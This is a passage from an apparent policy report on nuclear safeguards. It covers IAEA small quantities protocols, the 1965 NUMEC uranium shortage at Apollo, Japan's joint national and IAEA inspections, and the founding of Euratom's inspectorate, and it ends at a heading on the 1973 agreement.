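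A government with undeclared nuclear material also has a reason to avoid a week of detailed questions from a team of safeguards specialists, because the information the IAEA uses to evaluate a state includes what the state has provided voluntarily.

The effort to change small quantities protocols gives some idea of what persuasion can achieve. In 2005 the Board of Governors decided that the original wording was a weakness in the safeguards system, because it suspended the IAEA's right to verify anything in the country. The Director General repeatedly asked states to amend or rescind these protocols, and the IAEA offered to help. Twenty-two states still had the old wording in operation at the end of 2022, and 21 did a year later.

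In its statement for 2023, the IAEA warned that it would no longer draw safeguards conclusions for such states. Their number fell to 15 by the end of 2024 and to 13 by June 2025. Six states changed in 2024, compared with a net change of one the year before.

The warning may not explain all six. Bolivia and Saudi Arabia rescinded their protocols instead of amending them, and they may have done so because of their own nuclear plans, since the revised version is not available to a state that has or plans a nuclear facility. Other governments may have decided before they saw the warning. Still, the timing suggests that some governments respond more to a visible consequence than to an offer of help. Weak authorities would probably improve more slowly, since a government can amend a protocol by exchanging letters but needs years to recruit and train inspectors.

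Training and advice would do little about a state that has the skills but withholds cooperation. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, which the IAEA said seriously affected its work at the enrichment plants. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) noted "with grave concern" that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several plants.

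The IAEA's list of problem areas does not distinguish between inability and refusal to cooperate. An authority may fail to provide access because it has no legal power to make an operator admit inspectors, or because its government does not want them admitted. COMPASS might solve the first problem, but the second is a matter for the Board of Governors.

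## What happened in the United States when a national system worked without outside inspectors?

In 1965 American officials found that the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company, had lost track of enough highly enriched uranium to make several bombs at its fuel factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania. IAEA inspectors did not check the factory, so the United States government had to discover the loss, investigate it and judge its own supervision. Its agencies investigated until the early 1980s but never established where the uranium had gone.

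*The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary by Roger Mattson, contains much of the public record. Mattson, a former nuclear regulator, believes Israel obtained some of the uranium, but his collection includes a good deal of evidence against that view.

### Paying for losses

Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had worked on submarine reactors, founded NUMEC in 1957 with outside investors. The Apollo plant converted uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants produce, into oxides and carbides, then made these into reactor fuel. It also recovered uranium from scrap. Some of its uranium was 97.7% uranium-235, a grade that the United States used only in naval reactors.

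The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and supervised nuclear power, leased highly enriched uranium to NUMEC. The company kept the accounts and took physical inventories from time to time, and AEC officials surveyed its records. If uranium went missing, NUMEC paid for it. Shapiro told the commissioners in August 1965 that the company had paid up to $1 million for losses in earlier years.

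The AEC's staff admitted in February 1966 that their system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate, systematic diversion. Having to pay for lost uranium gave a company a reason to be careful with it, but a government that wanted a bomb could easily have covered the company's bill. The AEC valued 61 kg of missing uranium from one contract at $736,600, or about $12,000 a kilogram. At that price, the 25 kg that the IAEA now treats as a significant quantity would have cost about $300,000.

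### The 1965 inventory

The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) Oak Ridge office already had doubts about Apollo when it took a routine inventory there in early 1965. It found a large shortage, and Shapiro told the commissioners that work on naval fuel had generated some waste. From 1 to 12 November, staff from AEC headquarters and field offices surveyed the plant. They supervised a new inventory and used independent laboratory studies to look for the missing uranium.

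They concluded that the plant had lost 178 kg of uranium-235 since it began operating. They used NUMEC's records to attribute about 84 kg to known kinds of processing loss, but could not explain the other 93.8 kg. NUMEC paid for the missing material but later argued that other processing losses accounted for the rest.

The AEC said it had found no evidence of theft, but it had hardly looked for any. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Congress in February 1966 that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not need to investigate. In June the FBI interviewed Shapiro about whether he should register as an agent of a foreign government, but did not ask him about the missing uranium. In 1976 the attorney general ordered the FBI to investigate the disappearance for the first time.

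*Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (Gilinsky and Mattson, 2014) argues that the AEC discouraged a criminal investigation because publicity would have exposed its weak control over private firms and set back nuclear power. Victor Gilinsky was a commissioner at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work. Whether or not he and Mattson are right about the motive, the AEC had a clear conflict of interest, because a finding of theft would have shown that its own supervision had failed.

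### How much was missing?

Official reports give several totals for Apollo, all in kilograms of uranium-235. One comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

| Period | Amount | What it measures | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of operations to late 1965 | 178 | Total shortage | AEC, 1966 |
| Same period | 93.8 | Part of the 178 kg with no known cause | AEC, 1966 |
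| To the end of 1966 | about 260 | Total losses in NUMEC's records | GAO, 1967 |
| To the end of 1968 | 269 | Inventory difference | Department of Energy, 2001 |
| After 1968 | 76 | Inventory difference | Department of Energy, 2001 |
| Whole life of the plant | 345 | Sum of the two figures above | Department of Energy, 2001 |
| 1957 to 1978 | 463 | Inventory difference before clean-up | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1982 |
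| 1957 to 1982 | 368 | After recovery of 95 kg in the clean-up | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1982 |

"Inventory difference" is the American term for material unaccounted for. Most of the figures agree reasonably well once their dates and definitions are clear. The "200 pounds" in many accounts is the 93.8 kg that the AEC could not explain. Also subtracting the 31 kg that the operator estimated was still in the walls and floors reduces the last figure in the table to 337 kg. The Department of Energy's figure of 345 kg lies between the table's last figure and this reduced one.

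It is harder to say when the uranium disappeared. Gilinsky and Mattson write that more than 330 kg was missing by 1968, but the Department of Energy gives 269 kg for that date. The higher figure looks more like the total for the plant's whole life.

Even how the department divides the losses between earlier and later years is uncertain. If 269 kg was missing by the end of 1968 and 463 kg by 1978, another 194 kg disappeared after 1968, but the department counts only 76 kg for that period. The 118 kg difference is close to the 126 kg that the clean-up crews recovered or the operator estimated was still in the building. The department probably subtracted that uranium from the losses for the later years, although some of it may have settled in the plant before 1965.

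The total also rose by about 82 kg in the 14 months after the AEC's survey, compared with an average of about 22 kg a year until then. GAO wrote that "additional losses had been disclosed", which could mean new losses, late recognition of old ones, or both.

### Processing losses or diversion to Israel?

Charles Keller, who led Oak Ridge's oversight of uranium accounting at Apollo, thought NUMEC had probably lost most of the missing uranium through careless work. In 1979 he told the FBI that the plant had sloppy operations, missing records and poor sampling, and that stealing even 50 kg would have required a lot of collusion. But he added that if he were planning a theft, he would use exactly this kind of operation. Regulatory staff later concluded that removing uranium from Apollo would have been relatively easy.

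The clean-up partly supports Keller's explanation. The 126 kg in the building was more than a quarter of the 463 kg shortage, so the plant had retained a lot of the uranium that its books listed as missing. The other 337 kg may have left in waste that nobody measured properly, but investigators could not confirm this.

The case for diversion begins with NUMEC's business in Israel. The company had a joint venture with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission and regularly shipped nuclear goods to Israel. According to Gilinsky and Mattson, the AEC did not check these shipments at the time, and NUMEC lost a significantly larger share of its highly enriched uranium than other firms did. In 1968 an informant told the FBI how someone could have hidden uranium in the food irradiators that NUMEC built and exported, but he did not claim to have seen anyone do it.

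Only one witness is known to have described a shipment. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in March or April 1965 he had seen Shapiro pacing near the loading dock while two workers loaded what looked like uranium canisters onto a truck. He said the shipping order gave Israel as the destination, and that a manager later threatened to fire him if he talked. He spoke to the FBI 15 years after the event, and the plant's later owner had dismissed him in 1978. His account is specific enough that the FBI should have followed it up, but Mattson could not find out why the bureau dropped it. GAO thought in 1967 that the losses had built up over several years, so a single truckload would explain at most part of them.

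Gilinsky and Mattson also stress that four Israelis with intelligence connections visited Apollo in September 1968. NUMEC told the AEC that they had come to discuss plutonium-fuelled generators. The visit took place nearly three years after the AEC's survey, so it is weak evidence about the uranium already missing in 1965.

The strongest evidence for diversion is probably a set of environmental samples that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reportedly collected near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. Seaborg wrote in June 1978 that two government investigators had told him of enriched uranium found in Israel and traceable to the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. His notes also record an innocent explanation, that the United States had openly sold enriched uranium to Israel. Mattson replies that the authorised fuel was enriched to 93%, while the samples were enriched to 97.7%.

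If that figure is correct, the innocent explanation is wrong. But the CIA has not published the analysis or identified the laboratory that did it. The enrichment level would also point to Portsmouth and to naval fuel, but it would not prove that the uranium passed through Apollo or show how much reached Israel.

Officials who saw the secret evidence also disagreed. The CIA told regulators in 1978 that it had no hard evidence but considered diversion a likely possibility. A White House staff member who discussed the CIA's case with a senior CIA official in 1977 called it "persuasive, though not conclusive". FBI agents told GAO that they had circumstantial information but no substantive proof. GAO could not say in its 1978 report whether a diversion had occurred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. It also complained that the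 CIA and FBI had repeatedly refused to give it documents. GAO called these files "vital to a complete investigation", but its *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979) acknowledged that GAO could not compel their release.

Nobody has accounted for the 337 kg or publicly proved that anyone took uranium from Apollo. Shapiro, who died in 2016, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him.

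### Why the accounts could not settle it

The formula for material unaccounted for gives the same result whether 10 kg is in a ventilation duct or in a foreign laboratory. To distinguish the two, investigators need to know when and where in the plant the loss occurred and how large the measurement errors were. NUMEC's accounts were poor on all three points. *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues, 1978) quotes GAO's 1967 conclusion that the condition of the records prevented any firm finding on when or how the losses had occurred.

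Small measurement errors could also have produced large shortages. GAO calculated that the 260 kg missing by the end of 1966 was about 1.2% of NUMEC's receipts, which implies that the plant had received roughly 21,700 kg of uranium-235. The unexplained 93.8 kg is less than 0.5% of this. If NUMEC had understated the uranium in its products by that proportion, the whole amount would have appeared to be missing at Apollo when it was actually in customers' stores. The AEC's survey examined biased measurements in shipments to one customer.

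Such errors are easy to make. A lecture in Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *International Training Course on Nuclear Materials Accountability for Safeguards Purposes* (1980) warned that an unrepresentative sample can make even the best measurement wrong. It also described a common method in which an analyst weighs uranium oxide and calculates the uranium in it from the atomic weight. The conversion factor differs by nearly 0.2% between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, so a laboratory that used the wrong factor for everything Apollo received would have miscounted the uranium by about 40 kg. There is no evidence that NUMEC made this mistake.

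Fraud could have produced the same shortage. If NUMEC had shipped 30 kg to an accomplice abroad and both parties had recorded 20 kg, the other 10 kg would have appeared as a loss at Apollo. Only an inspector who weighed the shipment could have discovered the fraud.

A quick recount can sometimes resolve a discrepancy. GAO's *Alleged Missing Nuclear Material From DOE's Rocky Flats Weapons Production Plant* (1980) describes a plutonium shortage at the plant in June 1980. Staff had measured some material inaccurately and missed plutonium that they later found in waste drums and processing moulds. The July inventory showed a gain that offset the shortage. At Apollo, by contrast, investigators were trying to explain eight years of losses at once, and much of the physical evidence was long gone.

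### The rules that followed

In 1975 the government divided the AEC's work between two agencies. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection of private plants, while the other agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over promotion and the government's own sites. Private operators now had a regulator that was not also responsible for promoting their industry.

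The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), still had trouble explaining what had happened at Apollo. In 1977 its senior official, Lee Gossick, told Congress there was no evidence that anyone had stolen a significant amount of weapons-usable material. Gilinsky, by then a commissioner, objected that nobody could say this so categorically. The NRC then investigated Gossick's testimony. In an interview for the inquiry, a staff member who had not attended the CIA's briefing said that he and his colleagues had written "no evidence" in a report because none of them had any.

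NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie concluded that safeguards rules must assume that a diversion could have occurred. This was sensible, because a regulator can fix a weakness without proving that a thief has used it.

GAO's *An Unclassified Digest of a Classified Report* (1977) blamed the remaining problems partly on measurement limits and on delays in accounting for missing material. It advised the NRC to monitor each material balance area rather than each plant as a whole. In August 1977 the NRC and the energy department published their figures for inventory differences. GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) noted that these did not match the data Congress had received earlier. The agencies said the figures differed mainly because they had refined and expanded the data.

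Today Part 74 of the NRC's regulations governs "material control and accounting" at private plants. The control measures do not depend on a material balance. Larsen and colleagues list several, including a two-person rule, seals, checks on shipments before they leave, and exit monitors that detect nuclear material or the metal that might shield it. A guard with such a monitor at Apollo's loading dock would have been more useful than any later recalculation of the plant's accounts.

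The rules are strictest for the material that is easiest to use in a weapon. For the middle category, the rules, as published on FindLaw, require the plant's accounting managers to be independent of production. The plant must also separate key duties and put one person in overall charge who is senior enough to act independently.

For plants with at least 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, the NRC also sets limits on the inventory difference:

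- the operator must take a physical inventory at least every six months;
- it must investigate and report a difference that exceeds both 300 g of uranium-235 and three times the standard error;
- it must also investigate and report if the standard error reaches 0.1% of the "active inventory", which is roughly the material measured into, out of and inside the plant during the period.

A rough calculation shows how these limits might have worked at Apollo. The plant received an average of about 1,100 kg of uranium-235 every six months and presumably shipped nearly as much, which gives an active inventory of about 2,200 kg. A standard error of 0.1% would be 2.2 kg, so the operator would have had to report any difference above 6.6 kg. The 178 kg shortage averaged about 11 kg every six months and would have triggered a report very early. But the unexplained 93.8 kg averaged just under 6 kg every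 six months, so a thief who took that amount steadily from an otherwise well-run plant might have stayed below the limit. The NRC therefore also requires these plants to monitor individual processing steps for a sudden loss of 5 kg.

The Department of Energy sets the rules for its own sites, most of which contractors run. Its order on material control and accountability covers more kinds of material than the NRC's rules and is stricter for more dangerous material. Each site proposes a plan, including limits on its inventory differences, and the department must approve the plan. The department supervises sites it owns, much as the AEC did.

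Both agencies use a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, to track holdings and transfers. In an audit of the Department of Energy's accounts for 2000, the department's Office of Inspector General found apparent errors in the balances recorded for private licensees. An audit some years later found that the department could not accurately account for material at 15 of the 40 facilities reviewed, according to Government Executive's *IG* (2009). The amounts written off included 20.6 kg of enriched uranium and 45 g of plutonium. Neither reaches a significant quantity, but both exceed the few grams whose loss the domestic system aims to detect.

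The NRC has drawn milder criticism. Its Office of the Inspector General examined inspections at plants that make low-enriched fuel and recommended better communication between offices, stronger qualification of inspectors and updated training.

### What the IAEA may inspect

The United States' voluntary offer agreement took effect in December 1980, two years after Apollo stopped processing highly enriched uranium. The IAEA chooses facilities to inspect from a government list that excludes any with direct national security significance, and the government may later remove a plant from the list. An Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, has a similar national security exclusion.

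The list includes well over 200 sites, but the IAEA selects very few. Its budget is limited, and it has little reason to look for secret diversion to weapons in a country that openly has them. In recent years its inspections have centred on a store of surplus plutonium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Inspectors can verify that the plutonium is still there, but this does not test the accounts at a fuel factory in another state. The exclusion would also allow the United States to withhold a plant that makes naval fuel, and making such fuel was among the most sensitive work at Apollo.

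Regular IAEA inspection might well have exposed the shortage at Apollo sooner, because inspectors would have wanted a measured inventory long before the eighth year. But the inspectors could not have searched homes, questioned suspects or forced the CIA to release its samples, and Congress's auditors could not get the CIA's files either.

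## How does Japan's national inspectorate share the work with the IAEA?

The IAEA inspects Japan more than any other country. It spends over 20% of its worldwide inspection person-days there, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's briefing for plant operators (2026). The authority regulates Japan's nuclear industry and runs the national safeguards system, which has its own inspectors. They worked 1,954 person-days in 2025, almost always alongside IAEA inspectors.

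In Japan, national and IAEA inspectors often look at the same container on the same day, whereas at Apollo no outside inspectors checked the American government's work. The difficulty in Japan is deciding how much of the work the IAEA can safely leave to the national inspectors.

### The 1977 agreement

Japan's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in December 1977. It follows the IAEA's model closely, but Article 3 of *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (IAEA, 1978) requires the national system to include "independent verification" of nuclear material, which the model leaves optional. The Japanese government therefore cannot simply audit operators' paperwork.

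The protocol to the *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* divides the work:

- the two inspectorates carry out their inspections at the same time;
- IAEA inspectors watch the Japanese inspectors work, instead of repeating it, whenever watching is enough for the IAEA's purposes;
- Japan and the IAEA agree on an estimate of the inspection effort for each plant, which is normally the most that the IAEA will spend there.

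IAEA inspectors can observe Japan's inspectors and also perform tasks themselves, which Japan and the IAEA list in advance. During an inspection, IAEA inspectors may add an unforeseen task if it is essential and urgent and the IAEA could not otherwise achieve its purpose.

The limit on the IAEA's effort applies only while Japan keeps sending its reports, puts in the agreed inspection effort and meets its technical objective for the plant. This resembles the level II assurance of the 1970s, in that the state's work reduces the IAEA's.

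In Article 2, the IAEA promises Japan treatment "not less favourable" than it gives other states or a "group of States". In 1977 that group could only be Euratom. Japan's terms are very similar to those in the IAEA's 1973 agreement with Euratom and seven of its member states. The protocol to that agreement also lets IAEA inspectors rely on observation. The promise to Japan also covers terms the IAEA gives others later, so Japan could cite it when the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a closer partnership in 1992.

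Japan keeps this equality only if its system stays as functionally independent and technically effective as the others. But the comparison omits the important fact that several governments share Euratom's inspectorate, while Japan's inspectorate answers only to the government that the IAEA is checking.

### Who inspects for Japan?

The Nuclear Regulation Authority employs some inspectors directly, but most of them work for the Nuclear Material Control Center, a non-profit foundation in Tokyo with 174 staff and officers. The Nuclear Material Control Center (2026) says it was founded in 1972. In 1977 the government designated it to process safeguards data, and in 1999 to carry out inspections. Its inspectors started work in January 2000, and in 2025 they provided 93% of Japan's inspection person-days.

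The center also checks the accounts. In 2025, Japan's 2,177 licensed users of nuclear material sent the regulator 4,958 accounting reports, about three-quarters of them from very small users. The center's staff check the entries and prepare the reports that the foreign ministry sends to the IAEA. They also compare operators' figures with laboratory results, test whether each plant's measurement errors are as small as stated in its design information, and assess the material unaccounted for.

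According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's interim report on reforming national safeguards (2026), the center's inspectors handle routine inspections, while the regulator's own staff attend two less predictable kinds of visit. These are checks that a plant matches its declared design and "complementary access" visits, which look for undeclared material or activities under the Additional Protocol. The regulator's staff attend because IAEA inspectors may make an unexpected request during either kind of visit, and a government official needs the power to make the operator comply on the spot.

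The regulator took part in 89 design checks and 25 complementary access visits in 2025. In its briefing on safeguards topics (2026), it warned operators that they cannot refuse complementary access, even while responding to an accident. IAEA inspectors would expect to enter in the same protective clothing as the plant's staff, although safety would come first.

### A joint inspection, step by step

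Under the 1977 protocol, Japan draws up the general inspection schedule in cooperation with the IAEA. Before a routine inspection at a plant that makes fuel from plutonium, Japan tells the IAEA how many items Japanese inspectors will examine, what type they are and what they contain. The IAEA uses this information to decide, on statistical grounds, which Japanese inspections to attend. For a random inspection, the IAEA chooses the date and gives little notice.

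The regulator sends the center a written instruction, and the center's inspectors enter the plant with the IAEA's. They compare the ledger with the supporting papers, count containers and use radiation detectors to check what is inside. They also collect samples for chemical analysis. The protocol does not specify who picks each container.

Watching Japanese inspectors take measurements saves the IAEA work only to the extent that its own inspectors can check the instrument as well as the person using it. In the earlier example, a store holds 100 containers of plutonium, eight of which the government has secretly emptied. If Japanese inspectors measure a random 26 while IAEA inspectors watch, the IAEA has a 90% chance of finding an empty one only if it can trust that the government has not tampered with the detector. If IAEA inspectors measure nine of the 26 with equipment they have checked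 themselves, they have about a 50% chance of finding an empty one, whatever the other readings show.

The center's inspectors attach and remove seals, install cameras and review the recordings, some of which are sent remotely. The IAEA can rely on a seal that a Japanese inspector attached if its own staff can confirm that nobody has opened or replaced it. Operators must also protect the equipment. A draft rule in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's consultation on safeguards rules (2020) covered the reporting of damaged seals and cameras, and the regulator planned to check that operators had taken steps to prevent further damage.

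Most samples travel by road to the center's laboratory at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo. Its staff measure the concentration of uranium or plutonium and the proportions of the isotopes. The regulator's report on safeguards in 2025 (2026) states that the laboratory analysed 169 samples that year and compared the results with the operators' figures. Japan and the IAEA agreed that none of the differences mattered for safeguards.

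The center and the IAEA share a laboratory inside the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan. Samples arrive through a pneumatic tube. One instrument sends X-rays through a solution and measures the concentration of uranium from the energies that pass through. It then measures the ratio of uranium to plutonium from the X-rays that the two elements give off. If a litre contains 200 g of uranium and the ratio is 100 to 1, it contains 2 g of plutonium.

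Sharing a laboratory avoids the cost of building a second one, but a badly calibrated instrument could give both inspectorates the same wrong result. The IAEA could detect this by testing the instrument with samples whose contents only its staff know.

Japan gives the IAEA its inspectors' working papers after a joint inspection, and an inspection report after one the IAEA did not attend. Each side then reaches its own finding. The Nuclear Regulation Authority concluded for 2025 that all nuclear material in Japan was "properly accounted for and controlled by its licensees". The IAEA concluded that all of it had remained in peaceful activities. The Japanese finding is about the companies and laboratories that hold the material, while the IAEA's is also about the Japanese government.

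Sometimes neither inspectorate can measure the material, as with the fuel in the three reactors that melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in 2011. Cameras and radiation monitors run continuously to detect any undeclared removal, alongside extra checks used only at that site. These measures can show that the material has stayed inside, but not how much is there.

### Integrated safeguards and inspection effort

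Japan's Additional Protocol took effect in December 1999. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion about Japan for 2003 and has drawn it every year since. In 2004 it began to apply "integrated safeguards" in Japan, which combine ordinary inspections with Additional Protocol measures in states that have the broader conclusion. Because the IAEA had found no sign of a secret plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel, it could extend its time limit for detecting a loss of such fuel from three months to a year. It therefore no longer had to visit every reactor each quarter.

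Random inspections partly replace the regular visits. If someone removes fuel from a plant for 90 days of the year but can return it before any announced inspection, announced inspections will never find it missing. Assuming inspectors always notice missing fuel when they are there, two inspections on independently chosen random days have about a 43% chance of finding it missing, and four have about a 68% chance. The yearly inventory is still necessary to catch a permanent loss.

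Short-notice inspections are harder to carry out jointly. If Japanese inspectors have to come along, someone in the national system learns about the visit before it begins. The IAEA can limit the risk of a leak by telling the inspectors as late as possible. This is fairly easy at Rokkasho, where the center has an office in the same village as the reprocessing plant, but harder at a remote reactor.

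Safeguards specialists estimated in 2004 that integrated safeguards would save about 5% of the IAEA's person-days overall and about 20% at reactors and plants making low-enriched fuel. The savings in Japan are hard to tell because the IAEA publishes only worldwide totals for person-days, and the Japanese figures below come from long after the switch to integrated safeguards. Those figures combine the regulator's reports for 2022, 2024 and 2025. The regulator's own person-days include design checks and complementary access.

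| Year | Center's person-days | Regulator's person-days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,725 | 186 | 1,911 |
| 2023 | 1,925 | 254 | 2,179 |
| 2024 | 1,798 | 277 | 2,075 |
| 2025 | 1,810 | 308 | 2,118 |

These figures do not show that a long run of good conclusions keeps reducing the national workload. The type of plant probably explains much of this. The next table breaks down the 1,954 person-days of national inspection in 2025, excluding design checks and complementary access.

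| Type of site | Sites inspected | Person-days | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | 3 | 717 | 239 |
| Fuel fabrication | 6 | 336 | 56 |
| Research and other users | 44 | 608 | 14 |
| Research reactors | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Power reactors | 55 | 183 | 3 |
| Other | 4 | 30 | 8 |

A power reactor needed only about three person-days of Japanese inspection in the year, and reactor inspections together took less than a tenth of the total. Reprocessing took more than a third, although Tokai's plant is being dismantled and Rokkasho's is still officially under construction. Both sites still hold nuclear material, and inspectors cannot count plutonium in a tank of liquid the way they count fuel assemblies.

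A state-level approach has since replaced integrated safeguards. The IAEA approved Japan's in September 2016 and had applied it to every type of plant by April 2023. The IAEA is now reviewing the approach but has told Japan to expect only minor changes. It may change the number of short-notice random inspections at uranium fuel factories and of random inspections at reactors, and it may take more samples for chemical analysis at reprocessing plants.

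Since 2020, Japan's regulator has also inspected sites with small amounts of nuclear material without the IAEA, to which it passes the results. In 2025 its inspectors visited 13 such sites and spent 22 person-days there, about 1% of the national total. These visits could uncover poor record-keeping in places that the IAEA rarely has time to inspect.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan's inspectors and laboratory did not prevent a large discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant, which dissolved spent fuel in acid and separated the plutonium. In January 2003 the science ministry, then responsible for safeguards, announced that the plant had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the fuel should have contained. The shortfall was about 3% of the roughly 6,890 kg the plant had separated in that time, and it averaged roughly 8 kg a year, or one significant quantity.

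The expected amount came from the power companies' reactor calculations, which nobody could check by measurement until the plant dissolved the fuel. By April 2003 the ministry had explained about 147 kg of the shortfall. Some plutonium had gone into liquid waste or stayed in the fuel's metal tubes, and some had decayed into americium before the plant processed it. The remaining 59 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, which the ministry attributed to errors in the reactor calculations.

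This explanation is plausible, because a small error in the same direction adds up over 25 years, but it is not proven, because the fuel no longer existed to be measured again. The IAEA still drew its first broader conclusion for Japan for that year. More inspectors would not have made the reactor calculations more accurate, but Japan could have corrected for decay every year, before the total became alarming.

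Tokai's plutonium fuel plant had a different problem. By 1994 about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as powder in its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled it. The operator knew roughly where the plutonium was but could not measure it accurately through the equipment. It resolved most of the resulting discrepancy by taking the equipment apart and cleaning it to recover the powder, and by late 1996 less than 10 kg remained.

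### Preparing for Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant, with a design capacity of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, could produce much larger discrepancies than Tokai. If the unexplained difference were proportionally the same as Tokai's final 59 kg, it would be nearly 70 kg a year, or between eight and nine significant quantities. The shared laboratory can measure plutonium soon after the fuel dissolves but cannot correct a reactor calculation made years earlier.

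The regulator also expects Rokkasho to strain its own staff. The regulator's interim report of April 2026 proposed giving the center's inspectors the power to take part in design checks and complementary access. It also proposed making quality assurance a legal requirement for larger operators and letting the regulator order them to improve poor safeguards work. Some participants in the review wanted Japan first to settle how to divide the work between itself and the IAEA, although the two had signed an agreement on this nearly 50 years earlier.

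Another proposal is for operators to lend staff to the regulator and the center, where the staff would gain experience working with the IAEA. This would help spread scarce expertise. But it could weaken the functional independence that Japan promised in return for equal treatment with Euratom, so an engineer on loan from Rokkasho, for example, should at least not inspect that plant.

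## Why does Europe have its own nuclear inspectorate, and how did the IAEA come to accept it?

Europe's nuclear inspectorate is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, by a treaty that took effect on 1 January 1958. The European Commission runs Euratom's safeguards through inspectors who now belong to the Directorate-General for Energy. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the IAEA responsible for verification in non-nuclear-weapon states, Euratom's members already had an inspectorate and did not want a second one.

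### Why six countries accepted inspection

Euratom's founders wanted to build a nuclear industry together but distrusted each other. Ozga's *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (2001) describes French fears that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. The founders also needed American reactors and enriched uranium, and strict inspection would help persuade the United States to supply them.

Jean Monnet, a French diplomat, proposed in 1956 that Euratom should own all fissile material and use it only for peaceful purposes. France would not give up the option of building a bomb, and West Germany opposed common ownership. Under the final treaty, Euratom formally owned the plutonium and enriched uranium, but governments kept their national programmes and France remained free to make weapons. Britain withdrew from the talks, partly because its civil and military programmes were too closely connected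 for it to open one without exposing the other.

### What Euratom checks

Article 77 of the treaty requires the Commission to make sure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its intended use and that Euratom keeps its promises in agreements with other countries, such as uranium suppliers.

The IAEA has a narrower task than Euratom, which checks that nuclear material is used as declared. If a Dutch laboratory declares a batch of highly enriched uranium as fuel for a research reactor but uses it in an unrelated physics experiment, Euratom has a problem to investigate. The IAEA has no diversion to report, provided the uranium is still in the accounts and nobody is making a weapon. In France, making a bomb does not in itself break Euratom's rules, but secretly taking plutonium for a bomb while the accounts still describe it as reactor fuel would break them.

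Promises to suppliers require extra bookkeeping. Under the current rules, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), operators label material with a code for any conditions attached to it. When they mix materials, the conditions apply to a proportional share of the result. If a factory blends 40 kg of uranium under a supplier's conditions with 60 kg free of them, the conditions apply to 40% of the product and 40% of the scrap. The IAEA's inventory doesn't distinguish material by origin. Euratom's accounts also start at the uranium mine, while the IAEA's agreement with Euratom excludes mining and ore processing.

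Euratom has direct authority over operators, which the IAEA lacks. The operator of a Belgian reactor, for example, must report to the Commission within 15 days of the end of each month, even if nothing has changed. For each larger plant, the Commission also issues a decision fixing its material balance areas, measurement points and inventory procedures. Ozga notes that the Commission can set these rules without negotiation, whereas the IAEA must negotiate the equivalent document. The current regulation limits this power a little by requiring the Commission to consult the operator and the government closely, and to agree the arrangements for seals and cameras with the operator.

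Its inspectors also have wider access than the IAEA's. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015), Article 81 lets them go anywhere in the EU and gives them access to all places, data and people whose work involves safeguarded material or equipment. On a routine visit, IAEA inspectors may only go to agreed "strategic points" and look at the accounting and operating records. The Commission can turn to the European Court of Justice if an operator resists, and can impose sanctions for breaches.

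These powers cover civil material in France, but not plants or material that France has assigned to defence. If a French plant handles both civil and military material, its operator must account to the Commission for the civil part, although France can restrict access for national security reasons.

### The objection to self-inspection

Complaints about Euratom's special position began in its first years. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General, expected the IAEA to control all fissile material eventually and thought American support for Euratom undermined this. According to Ozga, Cole complained that the United States divided countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

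The dispute became more serious in the late 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If every state without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA inspectors, both Euratom and the IAEA would inspect five of Euratom's six members, while only Euratom would inspect France, which had tested a bomb in 1960. Plant operators in the other five countries would have to undergo more inspections and show their industrial secrets to more outsiders than their French competitors did.

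The Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom would amount to self-inspection by a group of Western allies. It was particularly worried about West Germany.

The term "self-inspection" fits Euratom less well than it fits a national authority. To hide a diversion with the inspectorate's help, the West German government would have needed officials from France, Italy and the other members to stay silent. France was especially unlikely to cooperate, since it had joined partly because it feared a German bomb. The objection to self-inspection is much stronger for a diversion that all the members supported, such as a joint European weapons programme, or one that they preferred to overlook for the sake of the alliance. Mutual suspicion would not expose either, so outsiders had good reason to want their own inspectors.

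The superpowers found the question so difficult that they left the safeguards article blank in the identical drafts they presented in August 1967. They added the text the following January. Article III of the treaty requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, but its fourth paragraph lets states conclude that agreement "either individually or together with other States".

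This wording does not mention Euratom, but it made a compromise possible. The Soviet Union could count on IAEA verification in West Germany, while Euratom's members could negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectorate. When signing, the members declared that the agreement must not affect their own or Euratom's rights and obligations.

### The 1973 agreement

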